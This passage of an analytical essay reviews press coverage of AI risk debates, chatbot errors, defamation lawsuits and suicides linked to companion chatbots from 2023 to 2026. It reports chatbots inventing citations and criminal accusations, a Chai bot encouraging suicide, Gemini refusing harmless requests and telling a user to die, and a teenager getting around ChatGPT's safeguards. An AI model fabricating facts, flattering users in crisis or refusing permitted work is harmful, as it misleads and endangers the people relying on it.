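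The philosopher Huw Price made the most careful case against dismissing the warnings in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to *Nature*'s editorial. The title sums up a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. On the simplest reading, a loss a thousand times greater deserves the same concern at a thousandth of the probability. The fact that a disaster has never happened is therefore a poor reason to ignore the risk. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that its rubber seals could fail in cold weather, managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

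Price suggests an upper limit on the acceptable risk of human extinction, based on commercial aviation. He assumes roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside must therefore be extremely confident that it will not happen, while people who want the risk taken seriously have much less to prove. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident.

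Richards and colleagues had anticipated part of this by comparing the argument to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation would justify almost anything, including bombing data centres. Price replies that the probabilities researchers had given for an AI disaster were far from tiny, so the argument does not need an infinite loss. But those probabilities were judgements with no record of past accuracy, and Richards and colleagues thought the true figure was very low. Price answers that risk managers often have to work with contested estimates because doing nothing is also a choice.

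Richards and colleagues' stronger objection was that people would see the danger coming. To do without humans, an AI would need automated mines, power stations and chip factories, or control of weapons of mass destruction. Each of these would take years to build, giving people chances to intervene. They acknowledged that an AI might manipulate people into acting for it, and proposed countering that by fighting today's scams and misinformation. These chances to intervene would help only if governments had decided beforehand what to watch for and when to stop, which would already mean treating the risk as a matter for policy.

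Price had signed the pause letter and co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he was not a neutral judge of *Nature*'s editorial. His rule is still sound, and it refutes the editorial's suggestion that only present risks are "actual" ones. But it doesn't determine how much money or newspaper space extinction risk should get, and a reader could accept it and still believe that the warnings had crowded out other news. Price wanted one community to work on both kinds of risk.

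In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls a talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that the people working on AI ethics and those working on AI safety "despise each other". Aaronson gave the talk weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the press did not create the quarrel, though it gave both sides a much larger audience.

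### The complaint that reporters were too trusting

Weiss-Blatt attacked the same coverage for different reasons. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she wrote that the pause letter offered rhetorical questions in place of evidence. She objected more to reporters repeating such warnings without examining the movements behind them, an argument she developed for Freethink. These were the rationality movement, which grew up around LessWrong and aims to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good. In Techdirt she estimated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014, and that one of them, Open Philanthropy, had provided over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds.

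Weiss-Blatt wanted reporters to ask who was giving a warning, what ideas had shaped it and who paid for the work. Those are fair questions, and coverage of the Future of Life Institute's funding shows why reporters needed to ask them. Reporters concentrated on Musk. Reuters had to correct a description of his foundation as the institute's primary donor, and Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that he had supplied nearly 90% of its funds. PC Gamer put his foundation's 2021 contribution at about $4.2 million. Weiss-Blatt's later Freethink article says that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency that year, which would make Musk's share of the combined amount less than 1%.

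Funding explains how campaigners could organise a letter, but not why Hinton or Bengio agreed with them. Weiss-Blatt also notes that many signatories of the pause letter did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. The signatures are therefore weaker evidence of fear about extinction, and they suggest that some people saw the campaign as a way to promote near-term concerns.

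Readers' tastes probably mattered as well. Weiss-Blatt reports that Microsoft's technology chief called Roose's column one of the most-read stories in the history of the *New York Times*, and that a *Guardian* writer said his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its best-case companion. Both remarks come from people with a stake in the matter and concern individual articles, but they suggest a simpler explanation than donors' influence, namely editors' incentive to publish what people read.

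Weiss-Blatt and colleagues agreed with Whittaker and Bender that existential risk got most of the attention while other risks got too little. But where Whittaker feared that companies would escape control as a result, Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors, two of whom worked on technology policy at free-market organisations, feared strict rules that would stop useful inventions.

Extinction warnings drew much more attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. He suggests that opposition to data centres, partly over electricity bills, had made the public more receptive to Coxon's warning. He also considers an "availability cascade", in which a claim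 seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Lichtenberg has no test that distinguishes these explanations. If the first is right, a near-term grievance helped an extinction warning to spread, which would be evidence against the idea that the two simply compete for attention.

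## 2023 and 2024: invented facts, false accusations and election fears

*The AI defamation claims are starting, as foretold* appeared in The Verge Today on 5 April 2023, two weeks after the date on the pause letter. It contrasted fears of "world-ending AI nightmare scenarios" with what it described as the clearest problem with AI search so far, which was that the technology "makes stuff up".

News stories often used the word "misinformation" for three different kinds of event. When a chatbot gets something wrong, the fault usually lies with the organisation that offered it to the public, and the ordinary law on careless statements applies, unless the person who relied on the answer had a professional duty to check it. When the error is a false accusation against a real person, the victim may never have used the chatbot, but can turn to defamation law or, in Europe, to the data protection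 law that the Garante had just used against OpenAI. When somebody uses AI to deceive, for example by imitating a politician's voice, the deceiver is to blame, and the relevant laws are those on fraud, elections and telephone calls.

### Errors

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. It had trained the model on texts including 48 million scientific papers, and advertised it as able to summarise academic literature and write encyclopedia articles. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) called some of its output "alarmingly plausible nonsense", and Meta closed the public demonstration after three days. The researchers' farewell message, reprinted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), thanked people for their feedback and did not mention errors.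 *MIT Technology Review*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, blamed a "blind spot" in big technology companies about the limits of language models.

VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recalled a year later that "hallucinations" had not yet been a mainstream word. Snoswell and Burgess compared Galactica's fate to Tay's, although Galactica went wrong without any provocation from trolls. ChatGPT soon made the same sort of mistake but became hugely popular. One likely reason for the different reception is that Meta had promoted Galactica as a source of knowledge, while most people first met ChatGPT as something to play with. Galactica's critics had identified a lasting problem before most people had used a chatbot.

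The error that made Google's Bard famous was much less informative. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Fortune (2023) pointed out that a telescope in Chile had captured one in 2004, long before Webb's launch. Reuters spotted the mistake on 8 February 2023, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that day. Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023) also blamed a company event that "failed to dazzle" and investors' worry that Google was falling behind Microsoft. That worry explains the fall better than the error does. Microsoft's demonstration of Bing the day before had contained errors too, but nobody had publicised them yet. The Bard story was about competition between two companies, and readers couldn't learn from one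 mistake in an advertisement how often chatbots were wrong.

A few weeks later, two New York lawyers provided a more useful example of the problem. Their client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that had hit his knee. On 1 March they filed a document citing court decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find. Steven Schwartz, who wrote it, had taken the cases from ChatGPT and later testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers filed excerpts from the invented decisions. One began with the wrongful death of George Varghese, then switched to a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. In *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), the judge called the fake decision's legal analysis "gibberish".

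Castel blamed the lawyers. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He was harder on their conduct after Avianca questioned the cases, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had owned up then. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they and their firm also had to write to each judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. Framing the case as professional misconduct fit the facts, but it left open what a company owes to people who use its chatbot without a lawyer's training or duties.

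In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares on the day his grandmother died. It answered that he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and customers had no reason to check one part of its website against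 another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Nobody has shown that this case involved an AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. An employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script. The ruling is more durable because it does not depend on the technology. Rivers thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. Other courts can apply that principle to any chatbot on a company's website, though a small-claims decision does not bind them.

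New York City's commissioner for small business, Kevin Kim, brought up the Air Canada case at a panel in March 2024. "That can't happen to government," he said. His department had helped create the MyCity chatbot, which was supposed to give business owners reliable information about city rules. On 29 March the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY published the results of their tests. The chatbot answered that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third nearly always is.

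The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot running and promised to make it "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), described the legal violations as potential, which was more careful wording than the monitor had used for Copilot.

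The chatbot was still running when Adams left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. His spokesperson said a member of his transition team had read the investigation and suggested the cut, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February. The press can seldom trace a decision so directly to its own work, but the reporting had not persuaded Adams to withdraw the chatbot, and it led to the shutdown when his successor needed to save money.

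In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which Google recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In its response, *AI Overviews*, Google explained that the advice about rocks came from satire that a geological software company had republished, and that advice like the glue came from jokes on forums. Many other screenshots were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. The company maintained that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", because it had built them to show only information that top search results support.

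This explanation is convincing for the rocks and the glue, where the program had found a source and presented its content as fact. Google's reassurance about accuracy was weaker, because it said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as an older search feature without giving a rate for either. The only figure it published, fewer than one violation of its content policies per 7 million queries, concerned harmful or obscene material, so a harmless-looking falsehood would not count. The screenshots were an equally poor measure of accuracy, since people shared answers that were obviously wrong. A slightly wrong summary of a company's legal history would not have been funny enough to share, but Google was later sued over this kind of error.

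### Accusations

Brian Hood, a regional mayor in Australia, had years earlier exposed bribery at a subsidiary of the country's central bank. ChatGPT generated a false account in which he was one of the criminals and had spent 30 months in jail. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood called this a "weird cocktail" in which correct names, dates and places surrounded the false conviction. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice. He said the company ignored it at first, then pointed to a small disclaimer on its website.

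Hood's plan to sue made international news in April 2023, when reporters expected it to become the first defamation case against a chatbot's maker. He dropped the plan because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. By then OpenAI had corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when asked about him, which also reduced the damages he could hope to win. Hood had pressed his case both in the media and through his lawyers, so the publicity may well have achieved more than the legal notice.

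The other famous case of that week concerned Jonathan Turley, a law professor in Washington. Another law professor, Eugene Volokh, had asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by academics at American law schools. Its answer said Turley had been accused of harassment on a trip to Alaska with students, and cited a *Washington Post* article. There had been no such trip, accusation or article. Turley described the experience in a newspaper column, and when the *Post*'s reporters asked Bing's chatbot the same question, it repeated the accusation and cited the column as a source. Turley did not sue. In December 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names, including Turley's and Hood's. That protects the two men but prevents the chatbot from discussing them at all, and it does nothing for people who have never contacted the company.

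Mark Walters, a radio host, brought the first American defamation claim over a chatbot's output to reach judgment. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary that falsely described Walters as involved in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out the court's three separate grounds. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew ChatGPT's limits and had seen repeated warnings. It also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, under either the ordinary test of carelessness or the stricter test for public figures. Finally, it found that he could not show any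 damage the law would compensate, because Riehl had realised the story was false.

As Tedone says, the result is hard to dispute on those facts, because only one person saw the accusation and he didn't believe it. But OpenAI won partly because sensible users were not supposed to believe its product, which is an awkward defence for a company that wants people to rely on that product. Tedone expects the defence to weaken as people come to trust chatbots more.

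Lawsuits have been rarer than 2023 coverage suggested they would be. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted only the eighth and ninth such claims in American courts in June 2026. Both alleged that an AI summary had exaggerated real allegations, a complaint people also make about newspapers. The law firm Benesch warned in *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) that early claimants were struggling because courts often found no liability where there were disclaimers or no proof of harm.

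Two later cases avoid the weaknesses of Walters's claim. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a Minnesota company is seeking over $100 million from Google because customers cancelled contracts after a Google AI tool published an invented statement about the company. In the other case, the activist Robert Starbuck relies on having warned Google. He complained publicly about Bard's false statements in December 2023 and February 2024, and sent Google letters in the summer of 2025. His lawsuit concerns what Google's AI produced after those letters, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. The warnings matter because an American public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model's state of mind doesn't help to prove this, but a company that has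 received a warning letter would struggle to claim it didn't know.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge let *Starbuck v. Google* go ahead (Adams, 2026). The judge took Starbuck's factual claims as true for the time being and left the novel questions about AI for later. Google had not argued that the statements were true, and for this motion it accepted that an AI's output could be defamatory. One piece of evidence in Starbuck's complaint is very weak: an "admission" by Google's AI that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him. Google answered that he could not accuse its AI of habitually making things up and also rely on its output as evidence in the same document. Chatbots don't ordinarily have access to records of other people's conversations, and an exact figure with no source is the kind of thing they invent.

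On 28 May 2026 a Munich court granted an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews that had linked publishers to subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, so the company lost the protection it has for ordinary search results. The court also found that the alleged connections appeared in none of the linked sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). That finding makes Google's claim that AI Overviews generally don't invent things look much weaker. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew better than to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, reporting for DW, the judges rejected this argument because the summary made sense on its own and gave no sign of being unreliable. Connor also reported that Google would appeal.

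The Munich judges and Rivers in British Columbia both refused to make the public responsible for checking a company's answers, while the Georgia court gave weight to warnings and to what one experienced user knew. Reporters in April 2023 were right that false accusations would persist, but wrong to expect that courts would soon settle who pays for them.

### Bias and the Gemini images

Google's next embarrassment, in February 2024, was more about politics than accuracy. Users of its Gemini chatbot, the successor to Bard, asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and got some who were Black or Asian. Requests for America's founding fathers had similar results, and some users found that Gemini refused to draw white people. Within days, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Google said it had adjusted the system to show a range of people, because older image generators drew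 every doctor as a white man, but had failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Gemini's pictures of soldiers were historical errors, but the coverage was mostly about bias. Until then, reporters who wrote about biased AI had usually meant systems that disadvantaged women or ethnic minorities, for instance in hiring or face recognition. Conservatives now applied the word to a company's attempt to correct for that, as they had a year earlier when ChatGPT praised Biden and not Trump. Both uses of the word assume that someone at the company chose what the system would favour, which was true of Gemini. The law offered little to either side, because discrimination law covers jobs, housing and services and hardly applies to inaccurate pictures. Google could fix the pictures, but the argument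 over whose values a chatbot should reflect has continued, and in July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

### Deception and the elections of 2024

The most confident predictions concerned deliberate deception. More than 60 countries were due to hold national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, with AI as a main reason. The same month, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls. American regulators fined him $6 million under rules against disguising a caller's number, and declared that existing limits on robocalls covered AI-generated voices. A state jury later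 acquitted him of criminal charges.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already argued against the general alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). People feared that AI would make false stories more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. The three researchers replied that false stories were already plentiful and that demand limits their influence. A small minority, usually with strong views, consume most of them. Better fakes would add little because crude ones already satisfied that audience, and because people who make true content can use the same tools. There was also little evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive.

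The 2024 elections mostly supported those who had doubted the fears about AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had earlier criticised Microsoft over Bing, examined all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of political AI content from that year. Their study for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no deceptive intent in half of them. Some of these came from campaigns that labelled their material, and in Venezuela journalists had used AI presenters to avoid persecution. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that similar content could have been made without AI at modest cost. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

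Neither source can rule out an effect. The 78 cases journalists collected include only those somebody had noticed, Meta has its own reputation to protect, and private messages are hard for anyone to study. The warnings may also have helped by making voters and platforms more alert. Still, forecasters predicted disruption that would have been hard to miss, and researchers looked for it. The predictions about 2024 were wrong, though that doesn't settle what more persuasive systems will do in later elections.

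Chatbots' own mistakes about elections received less attention but were better documented. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to questions voters might ask, such as where to vote. The raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate.

### Accuracy since then

The largest test of how chatbots handle news was published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information. The 45% therefore includes answers that were badly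 sourced but not necessarily false. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, and they tested free versions from the spring of 2025, which the companies have since replaced.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, measured only how often ten leading chatbots repeated false claims circulating in the news. The rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The chatbots could now search the web and tried to answer every question, so they gave wrong answers to some that they would previously have declined. The problem persisted in June 2026, when *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers* (Bonk, 2026) cited a recent study that found AI Overviews were regularly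 wrong and included facts their sources did not support.

Mata's lawyers were early examples of a common failing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, most often citations. By December 2025 it held more than 700 decisions, the great majority from that year. Part of the increase must come from wider use of AI and from judges who now know what to look for, so the total is weak evidence of whether any particular model invents more cases than ChatGPT did in 2023. But Schwartz's story had been reported around the world, and every lawyer in those later cases could have read it. The coverage had accurately described the danger and explained that the remedy was to look the case up, yet hundreds of people still did not do so.

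## From March 2023: suicides and self-harm linked to chatbots

Hood and Walters complained about false statements that chatbots had made about them to other people. A week before Hood's complaint made international news, a Belgian newspaper reported a death in which a chatbot may have harmed its own user. Such a case is much harder to judge than a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime, because no record can show what the person would have done without the conversation.

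### The Belgian case

In La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (28 March 2023), a widow described the end of her husband's life. The newspaper called them Claire and Pierre to protect their two young children. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. Over about two years he had become obsessively anxious about climate change, withdrawn from his family and come to believe that only technology could prevent disaster. For the six weeks before he died by suicide, he talked day and night to Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai.

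The newspaper read the conversations and found that the chatbot hardly ever contradicted him. It also told him it loved him. When he mentioned suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him, according to the summary in Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*. Claire was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist who had occasionally seen him agreed. But a different newspaper might have focused on the fact that a year earlier, before he found the app, Claire had been worried enough to send him to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no need for treatment.

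Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert who teaches at a Belgian business school, had introduced Claire to La Libre and sat in on the interview. Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, asked her what should happen next. She compared chatbots to medicines, which companies must test before selling, and wanted the EU to class chatbots as "high risk" or "unacceptable". She also suspected that people behind the avatar had been amusing themselves at Pierre's expense. Her evidence was thin, since she had found that the app's developers could not type replies in real time.

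Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, spoke to the family and called the death a serious precedent. In La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he announced a working group to propose changes to the EU's draft AI Act. The final Act of 2024 requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, a rule the European Commission had already proposed in 2021. Its ban on harmful manipulation is wider than the one in the Commission's draft, but there is no public sign that Michel's group was responsible. The Act has no rules specifically for companion chatbots.

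The Flemish public broadcaster VRT had known about the case for weeks without reporting it. According to Verheyden (2023), in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, VRT had asked the family's intermediary whether the man had had earlier psychological problems or a psychosis, and whether he was taking medication. The intermediary dismissed the questions as "intrusive" and "sensational" and said the aim was to discuss prevention, including a higher legal risk rating for such chatbots. VRT gave up the interview. Verheyden thought the published messages showed at most that the chatbot had not stopped him. That is generous to Chai, because some of the chatbot's replies treated his wish to die as an ordinary topic of conversation. But VRT was right to ask its questions, and the public never got full answers to them.

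### How the story changed

Chai had built its model on GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use. La Libre's introduction nevertheless described Eliza as a chatbot "using ChatGPT technology", which may have started the confusion. The Brussels Times named ChatGPT in its headline and attributed the technology to OpenAI. It corrected the article the next day, but the web address still includes ChatGPT's name. *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has a software-written summary and explanation. The summary names GPT-J, but the explanation refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot".

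The mistake matters because the two products were very different. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to present itself as a being with emotions. Chai, by contrast, offered characters such as a "possessive girlfriend". Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice that blaming EleutherAI would be inaccurate, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Readers who thought the story was about ChatGPT would have missed the point of this unusually frank statement of responsibility.

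Later coverage also gave the chatbot a larger part in the death. La Libre wrote that Eliza had done nothing to prevent it. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) said the chatbot "encouraged him" to kill himself after he proposed sacrificing himself. The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* presented a line about living together in paradise as the chatbot's answer to his suicidal thoughts, whereas La Libre had quoted it from an exchange about whether he loved Eliza more than his wife. The Markup then asked why people trust "chatbots like ChatGPT".

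*De Standaard*, another Belgian newspaper, tested the app. Its report, which readers translated as *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), found that a Chai character first tried to cheer up a reporter posing as a depressed user, but later encouraged suicide. Chai, which had only a handful of employees, added a message directing people to help. Vice later found that the app could still produce dangerous answers.

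Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, shared the story and demanded that people stop pretending there were no risks. The Future of Life Institute cited the death in its answers to sceptics of the letter. Within a few days, people had used the case to argue for regulating companion apps, distrusting ChatGPT and pausing the most powerful models. The app was built on a two-year-old open model, so only the argument for regulating companion apps had much to do with it.

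### Tessa and the Windsor intruder

The next chatbot scandal came in May 2023. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was promoting a chatbot called Tessa as a source of help while closing its helpline, whose staff had voted to unionize. Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and reported that it had recommended dieting. The association withdrew the chatbot within days.

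Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance, and in a trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, the chatbot had reduced their worries about weight and shape. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, later added generative AI. The charity's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the change, but Cass's chief executive said the contract covered it. Many headlines linked the failure to the loss of the helpline's staff, which made it a story about employers replacing people with machines. Hardly anyone asked who had approved the software change, although that question would have been more useful to the next charity to use a chatbot.

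Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. In October 2023 a judge in London sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

News reports covered these messages at length. The messages show how readily a companion chatbot could agree with anything, but not that the chatbot gave Chail the idea. He had been looking for ways to get close to the royal family for months before he created the companion on 2 December 2021. The judge accepted that he had lost touch with reality. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve in the last three weeks, but nobody could measure by how much.

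### Sewell Setzer and the message from Gemini

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His death became national news in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Character.AI let users talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. Garcia's complaint quoted her son's long romantic and sexual conversations with one of them.

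Kevin Roose, whose evening with Sydney had left him worried about chatbots' influence on their users, wrote the *New York Times* article about the case. Setzer had withdrawn from his friends and hobbies in favour of a chatbot, but Roose left open who or what was to blame. A therapist had diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder, and in one exchange Roose printed, the chatbot's reply urged him not to hurt himself.

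Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day the suit became news. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. She did not decide whether the app had caused the death. Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports, so no jury will decide that question either.

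In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of old age when it produced a message that called him a burden on society and asked him to die. Google told CBS News that the response was "non-sensical" and broke its rules, but the message was coherent. Reddy was frightened but unharmed, and he said he was concerned about someone receiving such a message while alone and in distress. The transcript was public and showed pages of homework questions with no obvious provocation, so it would have been hard for Google to blame the user, as Microsoft had with Copilot.

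### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Adam had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Their complaint quotes later conversations about suicide, which spanned months, and alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

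OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones, much as Microsoft had said of Bing. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had pointed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards. The referrals are relevant to blame, but the argument about terms is weak because the safeguards are meant to protect users like a distressed teenager who keeps trying to get around them.

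People disagreed about what kind of failure the case was. The family argued that ChatGPT's friendly, compliant manner came from deliberate design decisions that put users' engagement ahead of their safety (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to end in catastrophe, told Health Tech World (*Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert*) that ChatGPT's creators had not wanted this behaviour, and that it was "the seed of a problem that would grow catastrophic" in smarter systems.

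These accounts are partly compatible, since a company can deliberately train a model to please people without foreseeing that it will keep pleasing someone who is in danger. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If the family is right, OpenAI already knew enough to prevent the harm by making the product less ingratiating or ending conversations sooner. Soares's argument also requires that developers will keep failing to control what they train, even when they try hard. One case in which the company allegedly did not try hard enough is weak evidence for that, though it is stronger evidence than Sydney was because a real person talked to the chatbot for months.

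By December 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were before the San Francisco court, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One comes from Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died in Lebanon. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed that suit and two others in October. Families of adults have also sued, including the family of Austin Gordon, who was 40 and whose case is described in 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*.

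On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media.

### Companion chatbot laws

According to Verfassungsblog, OpenAI had not broken any federal statute in the Raine case, and the first American laws on companion chatbots came from the states. New York's governor signed one of them in May 2025, and it took effect that November. It requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The law protects both adults and children.

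California's governor signed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025. It adds duties towards children, including reminders to take a break and limits on sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots from children.

Federal officials investigated but were slower to make rules. In April 2025, two Democratic senators wrote to the makers of Character.AI, Replika and Chai about the safety of young users. That September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered six technology groups, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing that month. In *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) called the harms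 that parents described at the hearing the predictable result of lax regulation.

### Why the Belgian case changed so little

The Belgian death and the American ones differed in several ways. Pierre was an anonymous adult, while Setzer and Raine were children whose parents named them publicly. A newspaper published extracts from Pierre's conversations, while the American families filed their children's in court. Chai was a tiny company, while the American defendants included Google and OpenAI. Any of these differences might explain why legislators acted on the later cases, and the incidents in between help distinguish between these explanations.

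| Case | Made public | Person | What people could read | Company | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
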